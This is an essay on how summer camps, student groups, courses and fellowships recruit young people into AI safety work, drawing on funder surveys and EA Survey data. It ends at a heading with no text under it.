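# How outreach to teenagers and undergraduates shapes who enters AI safety and what they believe

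## How outreach to young people could shape a research field

The AI safety community is made up of people and organisations that work on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, through research, funding, governance or campaigning. These risks include human extinction, the loss of human control to AI systems, and the use of AI by a small group to seize extreme power. Since about 2012, people in this community have run summer camps, school programmes, scholarships and university groups for students who had not yet chosen a career, partly in the hope that some would go on to work on these risks.

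Early outreach here means any deliberate effort to interest school pupils or undergraduates in AI safety or in ideas that lead to it. It is one kind of field-building, which means increasing the number or skill of people in a field. Funders also call this capacity-building. A few camps and clubs would have little effect on a field as large as chemistry, but they could have more effect on AI safety because it is much smaller.

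### The size of the field and where its people came from

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, compared with 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 are in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations and estimated the safety staff at each. Readers pointed out errors in both directions. The list omits many Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who work on safety without using the label. It also counts too many people at some institutes that also work on other topics. An employee of one centre listed with 25 staff thought that perhaps a quarter of them belonged in the count.

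Other estimates depend on how broadly the field is defined. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity and one of the field's main recruiters, adopts McAleese's count in *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) and compares it with a few dozen full-time people in 2017. The charity has a stake in most of what it publishes on this subject. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, it says "only a few thousand people" are working on the most important challenges from AI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the safety staff inside the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

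According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, there is no good headcount of the field for 2026, but 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish technical AI safety research fellowships that year. That is about twice the number McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier. If even a third of them stay, one year's newcomers will make up a large part of the field, and the programmes that sent them there will have helped shape it.

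Many of the people already in AI safety came from two older movements. Effective altruism (EA), which tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good, was an early source of both recruits and money. The rationalist community is a network around the website LessWrong, concerned with reasoning well and with risks from AI. Its best-known writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, thinks that before 2023 many more people entered the field through EA than through AI safety directly, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety first. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest funder of AI safety field-building, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

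### From a first book to a job

The usual way in has five stages, though few people pass through all of them in order.

Outreach tends to begin with a book, a blog or a video. Older recruits often say they started with Yudkowsky's writing, including *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction, or with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Recruits then meet other people who take the ideas seriously, at a residential camp or in a student group. Adding more groups takes few staff. Kairos, which supports many of the AI safety groups at universities, had three employees until the spring of 2026.

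The next stage is a course. Student groups commonly offer an introductory fellowship, with weekly reading and discussion for six to eight weeks, and organisations such as BlueDot Impact teach similar material online. The mentorship stage that follows is also called a fellowship but is much more demanding, because a newcomer spends months on a research project under an established researcher. MATS, which Stanford students started as a part-time project, is the leading technical example. In policy, GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a supervised governance project that also connects fellows with a network of experts and strengthens their professional profile. The last stage is employment, sometimes at the organisation that supplied the mentor.

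According to Bergal, Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, went through nearly the whole sequence. Nanda read the Harry Potter story at 14 and found LessWrong and EA through it, attended the ESPR summer camp at 17 or 18, and made friends in the EA group at Cambridge. In the second year of university, Nanda had a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser that led to introductions to people working on AI safety. After graduating, Nanda did three research internships and then took a job at Anthropic. Until then Nanda had expected to go into finance and had come close to accepting an offer from a trading firm.

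Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive within his lifetime and that it was important for the process to go well. He did not know then that anybody worked on this, but at Harvard he met people who did. A small workshop in 2022 led to a teaching post at a machine learning bootcamp, which led to an internship, and a contact from the internship offered him a job.

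### Selecting, influencing, speeding up and putting off

Nadeau already had the concern when he joined the programmes. This is selection, a difference between participants and other people that existed before the programme began. But he calls his contact with the Harvard community "really counterfactual", because it turned a vague wish into something he could act on. That is influence, a change in a participant that would not have happened without the programme. He also credits the workshop with "a major acceleration" of his career, which is a separate effect, since someone who enters the field sooner might have entered it anyway.

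Other accounts that Bergal collected point more clearly to acceleration. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker in AI governance, guesses that friends at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously brought the change forward by about six months. Julian Hazell, who also worked on AI governance grants, would probably have found a way into the field regardless, but a career grant and a GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster. Bergal says she picked these stories by hand, and the people in them can only guess what would have happened without the programmes.

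Outreach can also put people off. 80,000 Hours warns that a bad first impression or unsuitable advice may discourage newcomers, and that the most capable may be the most easily put off because they have high standards and good alternatives. The charity believes that few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Its belief therefore rests on the experience of people who do outreach, who mostly meet the students who came back.

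An invented example separates these effects. Suppose 100 students join a university group and 25 of them later enter the field, but 15 of those 25 would have entered anyway. The group therefore added 10 people, though all 25 may remember it fondly. Suppose also that 4 of the other 75 would have entered the field if the group hadn't put them off.

| Invented example: 100 students join a group | Would have entered the field without it | Would not have entered without it |
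|---|---|---|
| Entered the field | 15 | 10 |
| Did not enter the field | 4 | 71 |

Of these students, 25 went into AI safety and 19 would have done so without the group, so the net gain is 6. If the group brought 5 of the 15 into the field two years earlier than they would have entered anyway, a headcount taken during those two years would overstate the lasting gain by 5.

Real estimates work the same way, except that somebody has to guess the decisive number. BlueDot Impact has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is right (1,000 divided by 1.1 is 909, which leaves 91 extra), though 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a note that future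 alumni, and alumni who later leave, complicate it. But nobody measured the 10%. At 2% the answer would be about 20 careers, and at 50% it would be about 330. The figure of nearly 1,000 alumni is also puzzling, because it is almost as many people as McAleese found in the entire field in 2025. Growth since then explains some of this, but BlueDot very likely also uses a looser definition of an AI safety job.

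### How selection alone can change a field

Even a programme that attracts only people who are already convinced can affect who enters AI safety. There are too few places for everyone who wants to work in the field, and having taken part in one programme helps a person get into the next.

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), which draws on interviews with employers and with experienced professionals trying to move into the field, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had completed and how well they spoke its vocabulary. These few interviews cannot show how common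 the practice is, especially as many of the professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article on the same theme. Where employers do screen this way, a student whose university has an AI safety group would have an advantage over an equally skilled and concerned student whose university has none, because the first is more likely to have attended the events and learned the vocabulary. This screening would change who enters the field without changing anyone's mind, and over several hundred hires the field would come to resemble the campuses where outreach takes place.

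If the number of jobs is fixed, the 10 people whom the group added in the invented example took posts that 10 others would have filled. The group then changed who was in the field but not the field's size. Such displacement may be only partial, because, according to 80,000 Hours, few of the hundreds of applicants for a typical post have what the employer wants, and some organisations struggle to hire anyone.

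### Three outcomes, and the people whom surveys miss

Early outreach could affect a field's composition, homogeneity and research priorities. Composition is who is in the field, by age, university, country, discipline and way of entry. Homogeneity is how similar the members are in background or belief. A field can have one kind of similarity without the other; people from a dozen countries may share the same forecast about AI, for example. Research priorities are the problems and methods to which a field devotes its people and money. Programmes for newcomers have some influence on these priorities, since somebody has to choose what the newcomers will be trained to do. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) treats the projects on offer at four fellowships as bets on where to train the next researchers. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley,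 estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 in fellowships of any other kind.

Most of the evidence on all three comes from people who stayed. Coefficient Giving's surveys went to people who already worked in the field or seemed likely to, and a majority of respondents credited some field-building programme with shaping their path. In the invented example, such a survey would reach the 25 who entered, who could guess whether they belong with the 15 or the 10. It would miss everyone in the bottom row of the table, including the 4 whom the group drove away.

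The gap matters even more for belief. If the group changed no one's opinions but the students who found its arguments weak stopped coming, the 25 who remained would still agree with one another far more than the original 100 did. A researcher who questioned only those 25 could not tell whether the course had persuaded them or the doubters had left.

Following up all participants, including those who left, solves only part of the problem. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. That figure takes the leavers into account, but it doesn't show what the same people would have done without MATS. To estimate that, a researcher needs a comparison group of similar people who did not attend. The most convenient method is a near-miss comparison between applicants who were only just admitted and those who were only just rejected, on the reasoning that little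 else separates them. Selective fellowships reject thousands of applicants, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that many of the most promising are rejected for fairly random reasons, which is the condition that a near-miss comparison requires.

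## Two surveys of how people came to AI safety

Coefficient Giving used a simpler method than a near-miss comparison to learn what its grants had achieved. In 2020 and 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it asked people in the field, or on their way into it, what had brought them there. The 2020 respondents also reported how old they were when they first encountered the ideas and how old they wished they had been.

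### Whom the funder asked in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran the 2020 survey, were interested in longtermist work, which aims to protect or improve the very long-run future. Many respondents focused on risks from advanced AI, but others worked on biosecurity or on building the EA movement, and a good number had not yet decided what to work on. The results therefore only roughly describe recruits to AI safety.

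Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people. Open Philanthropy wanted people who did longtermist work or might do it, whose careers looked especially valuable, whom the advisers had become aware of since mid-2017, and who knew the ideas well enough not to find the survey questions strange. One guideline for "especially valuable" was that the adviser would rather lose a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation than have the person magically barred from the field.

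Of the 242 people they invited, 217 answered, or about 89%. The questionnaire took around three hours, and respondents could keep $200 or give it to a charity. With a response rate that high, it hardly matters if enthusiasts were keener to reply. The invitations are a bigger problem, because advisers could recommend only people they knew of, and some advisers worked at organisations that appeared in the survey as possible influences. Somebody who came to AI safety from an ordinary machine learning laboratory, with no friends in EA, had little chance of an invitation. Rose and Zabel expected to have missed many people because the advisers didn't know them.

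They had also hoped to survey recent recruits but only partly succeeded. The typical respondent first heard of the ideas in 2015 and took another two to four years to come to an adviser's attention. Rose estimates in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the effects respondents described happened between 2015 and 2018.

### How Open Philanthropy scored the answers

The survey began with open questions. Respondents listed everything since the age of 11 that had raised their expected positive impact above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as siblings or classmates. They then picked the four most important items. They saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with EA or the rationalist community only after this, and rated each one.

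Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points. "Slightly helped" counted as 1 point, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10, and the matching ratings for hindering counted as −1, −3 and −10. A respondent could give the top rating at most three times. If someone said that an organisation had both slightly hindered and helped them, the two scores were averaged, giving (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point. At the end, respondents named the three influences from the list that had helped them most.

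Rose and Zabel reported most results both unweighted and weighted by how much good they and a group of advisers guessed each respondent's career would do. They stressed how uncertain these guesses were. The weighting mattered most for OpenAI, which did much better in the weighted results because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. An "influence" in this survey could therefore be a job someone already had, as well as something that led them to one.

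The open question received 867 answers. Between 45% and 50% of them clearly concerned EA or related ideas, and the rest included "inherent altruism" and "my mom". So although the respondents were chosen partly for their familiarity with EA, about half of what they thought had mattered most came from elsewhere.

The question format changed the ranking a great deal. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they wrote their own answers. Local and student EA groups rose from fourth or seventh place with the list to first, or a tie for first, without it. Rose also checked 50 responses in detail and found that about a fifth were inconsistent, because the respondent named one organisation, work or group among their top four factors but later preferred another they hadn't named.

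Rose suspects that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer based on whether they like it. But a list may also remind people of real effects they had forgotten, and Rose recommended giving roughly equal weight to each way of measuring. The discrepancy is mildly encouraging for student groups, which did best on the questions that didn't mention them. However, every respondent knew who was asking and why, which may have affected their answers.

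Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought that a few outreach efforts might be more than 100 times as important as others. The best performers on the list earned about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none earned more than a tenth of the total. The scale tends to narrow the gaps, since an event that changed someone's life could earn only ten times as many points as one that nudged them slightly. But the measures that did not use points showed no hundredfold gap either.

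### Students from a small set of universities

The median respondent first heard of EA or related ideas at 20, and the mean age was a little over 21. Open Philanthropy found that 27% had heard of them by 18, and Rose reports that 9% had by 16. About 36% of respondents first encountered the ideas partly through someone they knew, such as a friend, partner or relative, and no single person introduced more than two of them.

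Their education was more unusual than their age. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% had studied at one of the 15 top-ranked universities in the world. The share who had done so as undergraduates was 44%, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey, a much larger questionnaire run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities and open to anyone interested in EA.

Both samples consist of people EA had already reached, so EA's reach alone can't explain the gap between 44% and 15%. The advisers may have been more likely to pick graduates of these universities because both universities and advisers select for ability. Better student groups could also explain the gap, since Open Philanthropy found that groups at just four universities received between 40% and 55% of all the credit that respondents gave to groups. Or the advisers may have known more people from these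 universities because they had studied or recruited there. The survey can't separate these explanations, and the last would produce the same numbers even if the groups had influenced nobody.

### The age respondents wished for

Of the 217 respondents, 82% also said what the best age would have been for them to hear about EA or related ideas, and both the mean and the median were about 16. Many wished they had known before university because they would have chosen a different subject. Some would have liked to finish their soul-searching before they arrived so they could use their time there better. Among those who named an age below 16, some said they had already cared about ethics by then, and a few had been dissatisfied with what conventional good works achieved.

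The figure of 16 is approximate, because people answered in their own words and Rose converted the words to numbers. "In high school" became 16, and "the earlier the better" became 12. Three people did answer zero. Leaving out the six who wanted it as early as possible moves the mean only to 16.3, so they have little effect on the result. But since everyone who wrote "in high school" was counted as exactly 16, it is safer to say that the typical respondent wanted it at some point in secondary school.

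In Open Philanthropy's survey, only five people, about 3% of those who answered, would have preferred to hear two to four years later than they did. Three of them had heard at 18 or younger, and they made up about 6% of everyone who heard that young.

Rose raised two objections to this evidence. Respondents may want to present themselves as ideal EAs who would always have been sympathetic, and they may mistakenly remember holding their current beliefs when they were younger. After allowing for both, Rose still found the answers "a meaningful update" in favour of outreach in high schools.

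Neither objection addresses the people missing from the survey. Everyone who answered had ended up in or near longtermist work, and most were presumably glad they had. Someone who heard about AI risk at 15, found it frightening or silly, and went into an unrelated field was not invited. The 6% who regretted hearing about it so young are therefore 6% of a group for whom the funder thought the early introduction had turned out well.

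At the time, some people in EA were using similar evidence to argue for recruiting younger people. Buck Shlegeris, who now runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had asked fairly new longtermists at a small workshop whether they had heard of EA before turning 18, and about two thirds raised their hands. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Shlegeris (2020) took this as one reason to think that EA had given up on schools too soon. Shlegeris also estimated how much value is lost by waiting longer for younger recruits to start work. If work done now is worth 10% more than the same work done a year later, then recruiting someone four years younger is worth only about 66% as much (0.9 to the fourth power), though Shlegeris thought that lower recruitment costs might make up the difference.

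Peter Hurford, who had spent some time thinking about an earlier school programme, replied that a pupil has four years of university to lose interest before doing anything useful. Hurford also warned that good students like to please adults in authority, and may enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold very strongly. If so, an organiser who judged a school programme by its pupils' enthusiasm would overrate it.

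### What the wider EA Survey shows about age

Ben Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, objected that the workshop was unrepresentative and cited the EA Survey. Respondents who gave themselves the highest engagement score had first heard of EA at a median age of 22 and a mean age of 24, so most of them had not heard of it at school. David Moss, who analysed the 2019 data, added that fewer than 5% of all respondents had heard of EA before 18, and about 15% before 20. These figures are probably slightly too high, because Moss had to calculate each age from the person's year of birth and the year they remembered first hearing of EA.

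Average engagement was highest among people who got involved at about 20. Rose found that those who joined at 18, and those who joined between 15 and 17, were substantially more engaged than those who joined at 40. Todd had first written that people who joined at 18 were about as engaged as those who joined at 40, but posted a correction after Rose looked at the data more carefully, and described it as "an update in favour of outreach to young people".

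Moss then compared individual ages. People who joined at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who joined at 21, only slightly below the peak. Those who joined at 17 resembled those who joined at 22 or 23. People who joined at 15 or 16 were slightly less engaged still, at about the level of those who joined in their late twenties or thirties, but these estimates are very uncertain because so few respondents joined that young. The corrected data give no reason to think that teenagers make poor recruits or that 16 is a better age to join than 20.

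It is also unclear what the peak at 20 measures. Respondents rated their own engagement from 1 to 5, and Rose reproduces the description of the top level, which gives helping to lead an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organisation as examples. A second-year student at a university with a group can reach that level within months, whereas a pupil of 16 has no such group and a parent of 40 may have no free evenings. Todd similarly said that EA was probably less well set up for unusually young or old people. Moss doubted that this was the whole explanation, because people who had joined young in the movement's early years were by then well into their twenties and still rated themselves lower on average. Todd agreed that engagement was only a stand-in for impact, and thought a better analysis would count valuable career changes by age.

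| Sample | Event | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2020 respondents | First heard of EA or related ideas | 20 | about 21 |
| Most engaged respondents, EA Survey 2019 | First heard of EA | 22 | 24 |
| All respondents, EA Survey 2020 | First got involved in EA | 24 | 26 |

The surveys measured different things, which partly explains why more committed people appear in the table to have started younger. The age in the last row, from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, is higher partly because it records when people got involved, and people usually hear of a movement some time before that. Open Philanthropy also counted "EA-adjacent" ideas, so a teenager who read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* could count as having met them even without hearing of EA itself until university.

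The same difficulty affects the share of early starters. At least 9% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had heard by 16, against fewer than 5% of EA Survey respondents by 17, so early starters were roughly twice as common among the people the funder rated highly. An early start may have helped them, or teenagers who look for essays on superintelligence may be the sort who would have impressed the funder anyway. The wider definition may instead account for most of the difference.

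Rethink Priorities found that people who joined EA more recently were older on average when they joined, but suspects that dropouts explain this. Older members are less engaged on average, so they may be more likely to leave. If so, many of the older people who joined long ago would have left before the survey, making early recruits look younger than they were.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey three years later with 329 people, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents again listed, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their current career. Asya Bergal published the counts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and the table shows a selection of them.

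| Influence, 2023 survey | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

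Altogether, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Outreach aimed at teenagers came up much less often, with 7 mentions of the ESPR camp and 6 of the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students. These programmes took far fewer people than the university groups, so the low counts don't show that they had little effect on each participant.

Much of the list is also connected to EA. MacAskill and Singer are philosophers best known for their arguments about how to do good, and the conferences were EA conferences. Someone who followed this path would have encountered AI risk as one answer to the broader question of how to do the most good with a career. That could affect which people took an interest in AI risk, apart from any effect on how many did.

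### From "named as an influence" to "caused"

Bergal takes the surveys, together with many individual conversations, as evidence that deliberate efforts make a large difference to careers. The open question gives this reading some support, because respondents could name anything. In 2023 their answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity", yet a quarter of them used one of their four answers to name a university group. Politeness towards a funder is unlikely to explain so many mentions by itself. But for several reasons, far more people could have named a programme than would have stayed out of the field without it.

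The way respondents were found could have inflated the share who credited a student group. Bergal acknowledges that her team found them in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that themselves do field-building. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 of the 329 respondents came from organisations close to student groups, and that 48 of those 80 credited a group. The remaining 34 of the 82 mentions would then come from the other 249 respondents, a rate of 14%. The 25% in the table would be almost double that rate, even if every respondent answered honestly.

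Rose and Zabel guarded against one version of this in 2020. They lent their questionnaire to 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, so that each could survey people it was interested in, but they left those responses out of the published results. They still relied on advisers from some of the organisations under study. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these distortions when it uses the 2023 data, but the percentages in her table are based on the raw counts.

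Respondents were also answering a funder that could see their names. Six of the 217 respondents in 2020 worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own high ranking, partly for this reason and partly because people may have been crediting it for funding other things on the list. The questionnaire did encourage criticism, telling respondents that even weak negative impressions were useful. Bergal accepts that the 2023 respondents may also have thought of her team's grantees because her team was asking.

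The surveys also depend on memory. A person who has worked on AI safety for five years has told the story of how it began many times, to friends and in job applications, and a story needs turning points. Rose described the view that people overestimate how much particular events mattered in their lives, especially the less obvious ones, but was unsure how far to agree with it. On that view, the "top four" questions are the most reliable, because large effects are the most likely to be real. Even those answers can favor a retreat over a slow change of mind during two years of reading, because a retreat makes a better turning point in a story.

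In 2020 respondents had to compare themselves with siblings and classmates, which gave the survey a kind of comparison group. But respondents could only imagine how their own careers would have turned out without the student group, even though they knew how their classmates' careers had turned out.

Open Philanthropy noted that a fair number of the respondents who credited an EA group had founded it or helped to run it. This is the clearest sign of selection. A student who starts an EA group must already care about EA, so the group can hardly have caused that interest. It may still have had an effect, and some organisers said that running the group had made them more committed. The survey counted this the same way as persuading a newcomer.

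Routes can also substitute for one another. A student who never met the group at Cambridge might have found the 80,000 Hours website a year later, and someone who missed both might have read Bostrom. If respondents credit the route they happened to take, every route looks important even when losing any one of them would have changed little. The survey figures would then be better evidence of the combined effect of outreach than of the value of one more group, which is what a funder deciding whether to pay for that group needs to know.

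Rose acknowledged that the 2020 survey was mainly about "success stories", with little information about people who started on the path and left it, or who might have started under different conditions. Negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34 influences, but people whom an organisation had driven away completely weren't there to rate it, which limits what the low figure can show. Rose thought the survey could still pick up people who were partly put off, and it did. Respondents reported bad feelings and bad effects more often for organisations and works associated with the rationalist community than for the others, although some of the rationalist ones also ranked high for helpfulness.

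### What has changed since the surveys

Most of the effects in the 2023 survey date from 2020 to 2022. New routes into the field take time to appear in data like these. For example, only about 2% of Open Philanthropy's 2020 respondents mentioned a podcast as their introduction to EA or related ideas, compared with about 7% in the EA Survey of the same year. Open Philanthropy attributed the difference to a surge of newcomers in 2020, mostly from Sam Harris's podcast, who had joined too recently for the advisers to know them.

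MATS may be a similar case, since only six people named it in 2023, when it was still new. Bergal warns against using the 2023 figures to judge which influences matter most now. She expects university groups, written work, courses and events to remain important as categories, but she doesn't assume that any particular programme works as well as it did then.

Bergal sees a shift away from EA as the usual way into AI safety, and this is the larger change. The recent works she lists as popular are about AI from the start, including the scenario *AI 2027*, the video series *AI in Context* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who comes in through these works may never have read Singer or attended an EA conference. The typical recruit in the 2020 survey, a 20-year-old student at a famous university who was wondering how to do the most good, may therefore be a poor guide to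 the recruits of 2026.

The case for reaching people at 16 has also changed. Respondents in 2020 had taken two to four years to go from first hearing about the ideas to being noticed by an adviser, and hearing earlier seemed to offer a longer career with little downside. Many people in the field now expect very powerful AI within a few years, and a pupil who is 16 in 2026 will probably not finish a first degree until 2031 or 2032. Under Bergal's article, one commenter conceded that short timelines count somewhat against work with high-school students, but not against most other field-building, because some university students now do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter replied that some high-school students do too.

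## Residential programmes for gifted teenagers

People who wanted to reach school pupils often ran summer camps. A camp brings together a few dozen teenagers for ten days or two weeks with instructors, many of whom work on AI. This section covers SPARC in the United States, its European counterpart ESPR, and the Atlas Fellowship, which ran in 2022 and 2023. All three looked for exceptional ability, usually in mathematics, and received funding from Open Philanthropy.

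### SPARC and the next generation of AI researchers

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) began in 2012. Its founders included the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, the mathematician Yan Zhang, who directs the camp, and Anna Salamon and Andrew Critch, who also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) describes a two-week programme for 30 to 35 students a year, most of whom had won mathematics or computing olympiads. Zhang also tried admitting strong writers and original thinkers, and found that they brought something the olympiad winners lacked.

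Zhang thought such students did not mainly need more mathematics, so he taught social skills and led improvisation games. The camp also offered classes on cognitive biases and, in 2016 and 2017, more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), including "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught a class on optimisation. Guest speakers included people from OpenAI, Dropbox and Open Philanthropy itself.

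In 2015 SPARC won a three-year grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In the project summary, which appears in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality*, an explanation of a later grant, SPARC argued that AI's effect on society depends partly on who does the research. It wanted "the next generation of AI researchers" to consist of "thoughtful, intelligent, safety-conscious individuals". It proposed a camp for students such as International Mathematical Olympiad competitors, with teaching on how to choose a career, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration".

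Three years later, in the interview with Davey, Zhang said that there were many conversations about EA at the camp but "we don't push the students to become EA". Zhang said the official aim was to produce future leaders in any field, whether AI, academia, medicine or law. The camp itself may have changed by then. A former student wrote in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* that people around CFAR had started it to interest maths students in EA and AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and that its focus had since widened.

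Both statements could also be true. Instructors can leave every choice to their students and still influence those choices, if some of the most impressive adults the students have met work on AI safety and have two weeks to talk to them. SPARC's founders thought that conversations after class often had more effect than the classes, and they set aside time for one-to-one talks. A timetable is therefore weak evidence of how much influence the camp had.

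In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave SPARC $304,000 over two years. The camp then cost about $90,000 a year, and most of the people running it were unpaid. The grant was partly meant to relieve them of logistics so that they could do other work that Open Philanthropy thought important. Open Philanthropy said it also hoped to spread awareness of EA and of risks from AI among "some of the most mathematically talented young people in the US". It acknowledged that it could hardly judge results while the students were still in high school, so it relied on its high opinion of the instructors and on conversations with people who knew the camp.

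Another $700,000 followed in 2022, again for two years. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC* describes the final $180,000, given in August 2024, as an "exit grant".

### ESPR

The first European camp ran in 2016 as EuroSPARC and later became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR). Like SPARC, it looked for evidence of talent, such as olympiad results. Open Philanthropy's first grant to ESPR, made through CFAR, was $340,000 over two years for a two-week workshop for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact".

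Open Philanthropy later made a grant of $4,715,000, nearly fourteen times as much. It paid for camps for students up to the age of 20 and a residency programme in London for alumni. SPARC's 2016 grant had also covered alumni events. Anyone who credits one of these camps may therefore be crediting several years of contact with the people they met there, as well as the camp itself.

Accounts differ on how much ESPR focused on AI risk. Davey called it "explicitly focused on AI risk", but a call for applicants, *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, lists AI safety alongside game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic, communication and cognitive science. Neel Nanda, the DeepMind researcher who attended at 17, recalled that the camp did not strongly emphasise EA. The staff had closer ties to AI safety than the list of topics suggests. ESPR's staff page includes one instructor who is a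 Prague researcher interested in how AI systems could learn values, and another who also helps run a research programme on making AI beneficial. A former student returned to work at the camp from 2017 to 2021, and Zhang served as senior adviser.

### The Atlas Fellowship

Atlas spent far more on each student. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder announced the programme in 2022 in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. It offered a summer programme and a $50,000 scholarship for about 100 students aged 14 to 19 from anywhere in the world. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to start it, and the FTX Future Fund gave another $5 million, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million in December 2022 and another $2 million later. Its grants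 to the three programmes described here total about $15 million, and more than half went to Atlas.

Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for 2023 and closed that November. Vollmer gave three reasons for the closure in the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023). He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funders were no longer likely to pay for that. The programme had helped talented young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". He and other staff also thought that, with AI advancing rapidly, they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

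Organisers seldom say in public that their outreach worked less well than they had hoped, so Vollmer's second reason deserves more weight than the usual praise. But he didn't say how far Atlas fell short, and he judged it by whether fellows pursued ambitious projects, not by whether they entered AI safety.

Applicants got in mainly by solving problems. In 2023 the first stage took up to an hour, the second required two to five hours of short written answers, and the third was one or more video interviews. In the opening puzzle, Brett, who has gene A, is analysing the genes of Carmen, who may or may not have it, and Carmen is analysing the genes of Darius, who doesn't. Applicants were asked whether anyone with the gene is analysing someone without it. The answer is yes, because if Carmen has the gene, she and Darius are such a pair, and if she doesn't, Brett and she are. The second stage asked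 whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy the taste of human food or the sound of human music.

The Atlas Fellowship told applicants that if they enjoyed thinking about questions like those on its application form, they would probably enjoy the programme. This was sensible advice, but it meant that fellows were already similar when they arrived. A 16-year-old who will spend an evening on a question about aliens' taste in music, for no school credit, probably already likes the style of thinking that the camp taught. If Atlas alumni reason alike, selection may explain much of the similarity.

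Atlas counted 111 fellows from 18 countries in 2022, while Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a summary of its tax filings, gives 106. Atlas invited people from nontraditional backgrounds to apply and told those without medals or high test scores to try the problems anyway. Even so, The Perse School, a fee-paying school in Cambridge, reports in *Atlas Fellowship* that its pupils won four of the places in the first year. That is a lot for one school when about 100 places were open to worldwide competition, though it can't show what the whole group was like.

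According to the 2023 version of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, the core classes covered how to form accurate beliefs, markets, mathematical modelling, integrity and "agency" (the habit of acting on one's own initiative). Classes on machine learning, risks from advanced AI, global poverty and climate change were optional. Atlas said that it selected for rationality, intelligence and agency rather than for agreement with its values, and that it didn't design the programme to change career plans. As with SPARC, the funder was more definite than the organisers about what it hoped students would go on to do. Open Philanthropy had funded Atlas to help students "pursue highly impactful careers", as part of its work to increase the number of people reducing global catastrophic risks.

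### What became of the students

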